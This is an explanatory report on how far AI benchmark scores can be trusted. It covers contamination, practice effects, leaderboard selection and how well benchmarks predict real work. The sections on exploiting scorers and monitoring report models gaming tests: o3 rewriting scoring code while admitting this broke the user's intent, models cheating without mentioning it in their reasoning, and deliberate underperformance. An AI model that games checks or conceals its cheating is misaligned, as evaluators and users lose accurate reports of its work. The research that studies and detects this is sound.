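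Choosing a better comparison group corrects the percentile, but a single percentile can still hide large differences between skills. Compared with qualified lawyers, GPT-4 was well above average on multiple choice and near the bottom on writing, so its overall percentile described neither. Its results on other exams were also uneven. It reached about the 54th percentile in writing on the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school, but only the 8th to 22nd on a school exam in English literature. An employer who took "top 10%" to mean that GPT-4 could write like a good lawyer would have been wrong, even if the percentile had been right.

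Developers have long been able to build programs that pass human tests without a general ability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) notes that programmers who can see the puzzles in an intelligence test can work out a solution method themselves and write it into the program, much as happened with the ANALOGY program in the 1960s.

### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

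Some benchmarks reuse existing questions because these are easy to obtain, which can introduce a hidden bias. For example, the mathematics contest AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles larger numbers. Other benchmarks also test a skill besides the one they are named for. About a fifth require answers in a particular format, and a model that gets the format wrong may lose marks for a question it understood.

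The review shows that forecasters often have to judge a benchmark's validity for themselves. It doesn't show that half of all benchmarks are invalid, because a benchmark can be valid even if its paper doesn't argue for its validity. The review also covered only conference papers published up to 2024, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks borrowed from social science. Several tests of mathematical reasoning should give similar results (convergent validity), and the pattern of results should distinguish mathematics from other abilities (discriminant validity). Better language models tend to do better on almost everything, which makes the first check easy to pass and the second harder.

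### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Benchmarks are targets because developers use them to choose training methods and to advertise their models. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which the law operates, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise. Each has an equivalent in benchmarks:

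- In *regressional* Goodhart, the score is an imperfect guide to ability, so whoever selects the top scorer also selects for luck. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, that version will probably score lower on a new test.
- In *extremal* Goodhart, score and ability are linked over the usual range, but the link breaks at the extreme. A model that improves from 20% to 60% on a test of bug fixing has probably become better at programming. Improving from 85% to 95% may instead take knowledge of what a few faulty tests expect.
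- In *causal* Goodhart, ability raises the score, but other ways of raising the score don't raise the ability. General knowledge helps a model on MMLU, and so does practice at answering multiple-choice questions, which adds no knowledge.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone deliberately exploits the measure. A coding agent, for instance, might alter the program that checks its work.

The regressional kind of Goodhart's law is the easiest to correct, because a developer can retest the top-scoring model on new questions. The extremal kind is a particular problem for forecasters, because they extend trends beyond the range where anyone has checked the link between score and ability.

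### Questions the model has already seen

If a model remembers the answers to a share c of the questions and would solve any question honestly with probability p, its expected score is

score = c + (1 − c)·p

A model that can solve 60% of the questions without memorization but has memorized a fifth of the answers will score 68%. Researchers can find out how much of a score comes from memorization by writing new questions in the same style and comparing the results. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on newly written questions resembling GSM8K, which they attribute to likely contamination. This comparison is fair only if the new questions are as hard as the originals, which researchers can check by giving both sets to people or to models trained before the original test came out.

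Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data by searching for matching text. *BAITBENCH* (2026) summarises research showing that this misses paraphrased questions and datasets derived from the benchmark. Even if none of the test questions are in the training data, a developer who tests hundreds of versions on the same questions and keeps what works gradually fits the model to them.

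Agents with internet access can look up answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, reports effects of very different sizes. It says that models' performance fell by about 15% when the company Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks. On the 40 cybersecurity tasks of Cybench, however, NIST found only three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models it checked.

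### Practice on similar tasks

A developer can avoid every test question and still train a model on thousands of similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but show that it makes comparisons between models misleading. They tested 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted

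A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θ·N + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the accuracy from guessing. Accuracy starts to rise once log C passes c_e, and α sets how fast it rises. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. The researchers chose that date because that is when developers began to report practices such as adding instructions and sample answers to the pretraining text.

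They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and repeated the comparison. The material was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The table gives the newer models' advantage in percentage points.

| Test | Before equal practice | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
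| ARC-Challenge, rewritten in MMLU's format | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, rewritten in MMLU's format | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The remaining differences are not statistically significant. The last two rows help to rule out memorised answers as the main cause. Newer models had almost no advantage on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in their usual format, which compares full answers. The advantage appeared only when models had to answer the same questions with a letter. On MMLU, it nearly vanished when the researchers stopped asking for letters. The newer models were better at multiple choice, but they apparently didn't know more than older models trained with the same compute.

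Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the effect deliberately. Older models that they fine-tuned on the practice material scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than copies without that training. When they then trained both groups further on this material, the gap closed again.

Practice also changes when a capability seems to emerge. Without it, the older models started to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3×10^22 FLOPs. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at 5.6×10^20 FLOPs, about 23 times less compute. A straight line in the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. Part of the apparent jump on MMLU therefore came from models learning to handle the format. Giving models equal practice could make forecasts from small models more reliable, but they would describe models that have specialised in the task.

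A model that has practised on 600,000 mathematics examples may really be better at school mathematics, and more useful for it. But its score isn't evidence of a more efficient pretraining method or of a general improvement in reasoning. By the study's measure, giving models equal practice reduced the apparent progress since November 2023 about sixfold. These results cover models up to about 2024, so they don't show how much of the progress since then comes from practice.

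### Publishing only the best result

Developers can also raise a published score without changing the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions on the voting site Chatbot Arena and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

To see whether luck alone could help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, implying a standard deviation of roughly 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true rating.

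Real versions of a model also differ, which increases the possible gain from choosing the best one. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. Choosing the better version is reasonable, but that version may only be better at pleasing Arena voters. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little.

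Many of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the outcome. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing, because any gap between the copies must come from noise. Inflated ratings can also affect forecasts of other benchmarks. For example, Pimpale and colleagues used Arena ratings to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified.

### Exploiting the scoring program

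Many agent benchmarks use a program to check whether the model succeeded, and a model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes o3 changing the scoring code, or finding an answer that the scorer had already calculated and submitting it.

How often this happened depended strongly on the task. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its collection of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench's machine learning problems. It occurred in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring function may have prompted the model to look for a way around it, though the RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

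The model didn't seem to have misunderstood the task. On one problem, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces some of METR's results, in which o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions and 19 of 20 when METR asked for methods the designer had probably intended. With so few runs, the increase may be chance.

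Newer models still do this. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it has tested for cheating tried to cheat. In its cybersecurity tests, the rate of attempts ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes much of the difference in rates to training methods. These rates include attempts that may not have raised the score.

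Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor called BenchJack to look for exploitable flaws in benchmarks, and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks, and found 219 flaws across the ten. Typically, the model could alter the environment in which the scorer ran, the model could read the stored answers, or the scorer relied on output the model controlled. An earlier audit of ten agent benchmarks by ddkang, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, found shortcuts or impossible tasks in seven. In one benchmark, a language model acting as judge made mistakes about sums as simple as 45 + 8.

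A benchmark can be exploitable without anyone having exploited it, so these audits don't show that published scores are false. But Wang and colleagues describe a case where a model did exploit one. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' stored histories, which contained the real fixes. Without those answers it would have scored about 61%, or somewhat more if it could have solved some of those problems without copying.

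### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

Several of these problems came together in SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests check that a model's fix removes the bug and that everything else still works. Some of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed independently by three software engineers and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company tracked this kind of ability as part of its framework for managing dangerous capabilities.

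SWE-bench Verified became a standard way to advertise coding models. But the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It described the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One problem came from a repair that had fixed three bugs, but the problem's description covered only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous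 faults.

The 59.4% applies only to these hard problems, so it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, which helps explain why the forecasts of 88% and 94.2% for the end of 2025 were too high.

The other reason was that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID number.

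Faulty tests lower scores and exposure raises them, but the two errors don't simply cancel. If a test requires a function name that the problem doesn't mention, a model that remembers the original fix can pass, while a better programmer that has never seen it will probably fail. Two models with quite different abilities can therefore get the same score. A model that scores 80.9% solved nearly 97% of the other problems if it passed none of the 82 faulty ones, but only about 89% if it passed 31 of them.

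OpenAI concluded that improvements on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, stopped reporting its scores and urged other developers to do the same. The evidence for faulty tests is strong. The evidence also shows that exposure happened, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points it added to any model's score. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a temporary replacement because its check found less contamination there and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

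### What gaming does to a forecast

Suppose the best model's true success rate rises by five points with every release. The table shows the scores a forecaster would see if gaming added a constant eight points, if the amount it added grew by four points with each release, or if it began with the fourth release. The last row is a straight-line forecast from the first four releases. All the numbers are invented.

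| Release | True rate | Constant gaming | Growing gaming | Sudden gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 63% | 59% | 55% |
| 3 | 60% | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| 4 | 65% | 73% | 77% | 77% |
| Forecast for 5 | 70% | 78% | 86% | 82% |

If the amount of gaming stays constant, every forecast is too high by the same amount, but the measured rate of progress is unchanged. If gaming grows over time, progress looks almost twice as fast as it is, so the error increases the further the forecaster looks ahead. If gaming appears suddenly, the jump in scores looks like a breakthrough, and the model seems to get worse when evaluators fix the flaw.

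A backtest doesn't catch this, because a forecasting method can look very accurate when gaming inflates both the older and the newer scores. A forecaster who predicts 86% for the fifth release may be right about the score but overestimate the ability by 16 points.

Gaming distorts scores most when the true success rate is low. If a model solves a share p of tasks legitimately and passes a share q of the rest by gaming them, its score is p + (1 − p)·q. With q = 10%, a true rate of 90% gives a score of 91%, but a true rate of 1% gives a score of about 11%. Forecasters who look for rare early successes should therefore read the successful attempts before extending the trend. Models can also score below their ability because evaluators test them badly or because they deliberately underperform.

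### Which remedies help?

Private questions make contamination less likely, but every test reveals them to someone. Companies that serve their own models on Chatbot Arena receive all the prompts that users send to those models, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI have each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Private questions also don't fix a weak scoring program or stop a developer from publishing only its best result. To reduce selective reporting, Singh and colleagues propose that the Arena permanently publish every score and limit the number of private model versions a developer can test.

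New questions help only while they stay new, and someone has to write them and match their difficulty to that of the old ones. They also don't remove the effect of practice, because a model trained on thousands of similar problems will do well on new ones too. To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same practice before the test. That requires permission to fine-tune the models, which outsiders rarely have for the most advanced systems, and enough suitable practice material, which they rarely have for tasks that take days.

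Evaluators can repair some scoring programs before using them. Wang and colleagues repeatedly attacked and patched the scorers of four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, which cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. Within three rounds, BenchJack could no longer find a working attack on two of the benchmarks, though attacks it cannot find may still work. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks it used were exploitable. The models' developers removed the stored histories that gave away answers, reviewed the models' runs and found no significant reward hacking.

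Reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model did, can catch gaming that the scorer misses. METR excludes successful reward hacking from its published results but warns that it may miss some. It tried two detection methods on runs by an older Claude model. They found five cases in total, but only two were caught by both methods, so both may have missed others. NIST found that automated reviewers were more reliable when given the intended solution. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, used language models to read every attempt, followed by a manual check of each suspected exploit. It counted an exploit only if the model's commands showed its purpose, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal.

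The evidence on whether a model's written reasoning reveals cheating is mixed. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. Both can be true if simple exploits need no written reasoning. METR also warns that training a model to avoid detection by a monitor may teach it to cheat less visibly, so a fall in detected cases doesn't necessarily mean less cheating.

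A common reply is that contamination often doesn't change how models rank, because their scores all rise together if every model has seen roughly the same leaked questions. This is reasonable when developers train on similar data. Some tests need no correction at all, such as ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in their usual format, where newer models had no hidden advantage.

But models sometimes differ greatly in exposure and practice. Before they were given equal practice, Qwen 1.5 clearly outperformed Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored no better than guessing. Afterwards, the three families improved with compute in much the same way. A correct ranking is also not enough for many forecasts. A company can use it to choose which of two models to buy, but not to predict when a model will be able to fix nine out of ten bugs, because every score in the ranking could be ten points too high.

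## How well do test scores predict performance at real work?

Even when a benchmark hasn't been gamed, its scores usually overstate how much real work a model can do without help. Scores predict performance well when the work resembles the test, with a complete task description and a quick way to check the result, but poorly when the work requires deciding what is worth doing or noticing that the instructions are wrong.

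### Why honest scores still mislead

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can check, because expert graders are expensive and often disagree. Developers prefer the same tasks for reinforcement learning, for much the same reasons. Training therefore improves models fastest at the kind of work that benchmarks contain, even if no developer trains on the test itself. It is hard to train a model this way to choose a new research direction, because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as Newsroom America notes in its summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

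Test tasks are also simpler than real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a list of these differences from METR's original paper on time horizons. None of METR's tasks involved working with or against other agents, and few carried a penalty for a single mistake or required careful use of a limited resource. The environment typically changed only when the model changed it. In a real job, a colleague may rewrite the code overnight, and a deleted customer database may be impossible to recover.

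METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". On the messier half, none of the models tested, all from early 2025 or before, succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result because these tasks are the most realistic. But the models are now old, and messy tasks may also be harder for other reasons, so the figure doesn't show how much messiness alone reduces a model's success rate today.

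The best-known time horizons also use a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from an unsupervised worker. Whether it is good enough depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, checking the agent's attempt takes v hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person has to redo every failure from scratch, the average time per task is

v + (1 − p)·T

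If a person checks an agent's work and redoes the task whenever the agent fails, delegating saves time only if p > v/T, where p is the agent's success rate, v is the time the check takes, and T is the time the person would need to do the task alone. At a 50% success rate, delegating a three-hour task with a half-hour check takes the person two hours on average. If the check takes two hours, the average is three and a half hours, which is longer than doing the task alone. A model with a given score can therefore be useful for a program with good automatic tests but useless for a legal memo if a lawyer has to reread every source. The calculation assumes that the person catches every failure.

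### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on real work. An AI agent reviewed tasks that OpenAI's researchers had given to coding agents and judged whether each had succeeded. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the success rates may not be typical of everything the researchers delegated.

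A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out in November and used an updated method. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
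| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegated. If they stopped delegating tasks the models were likely to fail, the rates would rise even if the models hadn't improved. If they started delegating harder tasks, the rates would understate the improvement. A benchmark avoids this problem because every model gets the same tasks.

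Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. Agent benchmarks cover programming more thoroughly than any other subject, so a forecaster who knew only the benchmark scores might have expected agents to do better on the coding tasks. The two kinds of task may differ in length, though, which would explain some of the gap.

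*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second result as agents failing 75% of the coding tasks. This overstates the failures, because some of those tasks succeeded after a person stepped in. OpenAI's September report found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention. An agent that needs a correction halfway through a task can still save a person most of a day's work.

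OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. When a survey posed a hypothetical trade, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them. The September report also states that OpenAI has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

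### Is the gap really 33-fold?

To test the benchmark trend against the internal data, Naam estimated an 80% time horizon for models used inside OpenAI and Google from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times the horizon for real tasks in OpenAI's data and 41 times the horizon in Google's. Naam also estimated that the best model on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

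These last ratios imply an 80% horizon for real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If the first comparison is based on the same figures, the benchmark estimate for the same models was six to seven hours.

A rough check is possible with OpenAI's published success rates. Place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draw a curve of the kind METR uses through the two points for each month:

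| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is between METR's estimates of 3.6 and seven months for benchmark tasks. The 80% horizon barely changed, and Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Agents seem to have become much better at hard tasks without becoming much more reliable on easy ones, but two data points can't establish this, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data.

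One of three objections to the comparison that Naam discusses is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, since converting an index score into a horizon could introduce errors. This can explain only part of the gap. METR directly measured an 80% horizon of about three hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, although this compares models from different companies.

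Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of other developers. Mowshowitz cites METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. But a lead at Anthropic can't explain why OpenAI's and Google's own models did so much worse on real tasks than their benchmark scores suggested. Such a lead would matter more for predicting what the best model from any developer can do, and there is little public evidence about that. Naam points out that Anthropic has not released comparable data and urges it to do so. METR saw internal evidence at Anthropic, but much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

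The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for the impossible, such as making an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a METR curve with a typical slope (β = 0.86), raising the required success rate from 80% to 94% cuts the horizon to a fifth. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. Still, an employer may reasonably count some of these cases against the agent, because a good employee would notice the problem and report it.

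The choice of whose time to measure may matter even more. Witkin reports that when METR tested models on problems from its own code, the staff who maintained that code solved them five to 18 times faster than the outside professionals METR pays to time its tasks. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task OpenAI rates at 12 minutes might count as one to nearly four hours on METR's scale. This would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. METR's comparison covered only a few problems, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

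Naam's data are good evidence that a horizon estimated from benchmarks is not the length of task a company can safely hand to a model. They are much weaker evidence that models are 33 times less capable than the benchmarks suggest, because the two estimates behind that ratio measure success and human time differently.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR has tried to measure the harder kind of work directly. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included open-ended tasks from AI research. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

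Models are improving on these tasks too. According to Newsroom America, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A model could presumably meet this bar without being useful to METR's staff. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters can extrapolate little from two verbal ratings a year apart, whereas they can extend a line through dozens of time horizons.

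METR saw a similar contrast within one model, Claude Mythos 5. In June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR tentatively reached a similar view of its successor, Mythos 5.2, even though that model had improved on checkable tasks.

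In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI reports testing six recent models on tasks from its own work and grading them by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it risky to let a model grade such tasks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

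GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. A company choosing between them by the index would have had no reason to prefer either. The result comes from one organisation's tasks and graders. Another employer might find a different gap or even the opposite order, which is a reason for employers to test models on their own work.

Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people confuse models being worse at a task with models improving slowly at it. Todd says models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that their research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but probably still fast. Todd expects the gaps to close because skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to others, and because the usual training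 methods also work when checking takes longer.

The change in METR's ratings for designing evaluations supports the claim of rapid progress, but some of Todd's evidence comes from benchmarks, such as a collection of more than a thousand conceptual arguments. Building such a benchmark requires turning a vague skill into scored questions, which removes some of what makes the skill hard to check. Scores on hard-to-check subjects may therefore overstate real performance too. If Todd is right about the delay, judgement will not remain a barrier for long, but a forecast that applies today's coding scores to a whole research job will still be a couple of years early.

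### When better tools do not bring better outcomes

A model can do well on its part of a job without improving the final result much. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. A novice with a correct written answer still has to handle the equipment, follow the steps in order and recognise when something has gone wrong, and a question-and-answer benchmark doesn't test these skills.

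The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. With two equal groups in which a tenth of people would normally finish, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly ten percentage points. The result also applies only to the models of that time. A government deciding whether today's models help novices in a laboratory would need a new trial, which would take much longer than running a benchmark.

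Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise as much as releases, so users seem to have gained less than the number of releases suggests.

A simple model shows how such a gap can arise. If coding takes up a share s of the work behind a release and becomes k times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

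1 / (1 − s + s/k)

An increase of 180% means k = 2.8. With s = 0.36, the whole process becomes 1.3 times as fast, which would match the 30% rise in releases. If coding then became instantaneous, releases would be only 56% above their original rate. The value of s is chosen to fit the result, and other causes are possible, such as developers using AI for small projects that they never release. But the model shows why a forecaster can correctly predict a large gain on coding benchmarks and still greatly overestimate the number of finished products. The estimate would change if AI also took over testing, review and the choice of what to build.

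Measures of scientific work have the same problem. OpenAI warned in its September report that counts of code and experiments are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. On average, scientists followed up on the model's output after about a third of their requests, asking it to clarify, check or revise something. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when a request needed more expertise. Follow-ups take scientists' time, which a score for the finished answer leaves out, though they don't always mean the first answer was bad.

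### Achievements beyond the time horizon

Real achievements can also exceed what test scores suggest. The web browser and C compiler that Cotra pointed to were far larger projects than one would expect from the best 50% horizon of the time, which was about 12 hours. The Navier–Stokes solution is a more extreme case. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of continuous work if all of them ran the whole time. No sensible extrapolation of a horizon measured in hours would have predicted that this problem would be solved next.

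Unlike most jobs, these projects produced work that a computer could check reliably. It can run test programs to see whether a compiler translates them correctly, and it can check a formal proof line by line. Agents can therefore try many approaches, discard the failures and build on whatever passes. With enough attempts and a reliable checker, even agents that rarely succeed can produce a correct result, although extra attempts help less when the agents make the same mistakes.

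For a company that needs 10,000 correct invoices, every failure counts. For a goal such as a scientific breakthrough, Lewis argues, any success rate above zero could be transformative, and further improvement matters less. A rise from 0% to 1% can therefore be worth more than a rise from 50% to 90% when the user needs a single success rather than consistent reliability.

Time horizons therefore overestimated how well models would do ordinary work delegated to them inside companies, but underestimated how well they would do on some of the largest projects whose results can be checked. No single conversion factor, such as dividing every benchmark horizon by 33, would correct both errors.

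### Which work can benchmarks predict?

Benchmarks best predict performance at well-specified programming, formal mathematics and similar work in which a user can easily check each result and try again after a failure. One example is fixing a bug that has a clear report and thorough tests. For such work, a rising score on a valid test is strong evidence that models will become more useful, and a forecast based on that score can be too cautious if many agents can work on one problem at once.

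Benchmarks are much less reliable for long assignments with vague goals, for work in which a single error is costly, and for results that depend on other people or on physical skill. In these areas, a large difference in scores still usually identifies the better model, as Lewis argues, but it doesn't show how much better it will be at the job. Epoch AI's test shows that even models with tied scores may not be equally good.

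To predict when a particular firm can delegate a particular job, a forecaster therefore needs a sample of that firm's own tasks. Someone has to give the same sample to each new model, grade the results by hand and record every intervention. OpenAI's internal figures come close to this, but its researchers could choose different tasks each month. With a fixed sample, a rise from 23% to 46% would measure the improvement in the agents, and the firm could compare it with the rise in benchmark scores over the same months. After several models, the firm would know how much improvement in its own work usually accompanies a ten-point gain on a public test.

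## How can developers act on thresholds they cannot predict exactly?

Developers can act before they are certain by setting a warning level well below the ability that worries them and accepting that some warnings will be false. How far below depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests, how long the safeguards take to build and how wrong the test might be. In November 2026 Anthropic went further and declared that it had met one of its thresholds because of what it expected from future models.

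### What a threshold contains

A threshold in a developer's safety policy combines a description of a dangerous ability, a way to tell when a model is close to it, and a list of safeguards that must be ready by then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that might cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

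These thresholds describe real-world effects, so no benchmark score can settle whether a model has reached them. Evaluators usually start with easier tests. A model that fails a written exam on laboratory methods probably can't guide a novice through an experiment, but passing the exam does little to show that it can. Once models pass all the easy tests, the developer loses its simplest way of ruling out the danger. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is realistic, but it leaves the company to judge what counts as crossing after it has seen the results.

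The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less automatic. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, Semafor reports, the company would have stopped training a model that reached a particular threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

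### When to test

The first published frameworks tied testing mainly to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework used a sixfold increase. Both added a check every three months for improvements from fine-tuning. Anthropic also aimed for a safety buffer of six times the effective compute, deliberately larger than the fourfold interval between tests.

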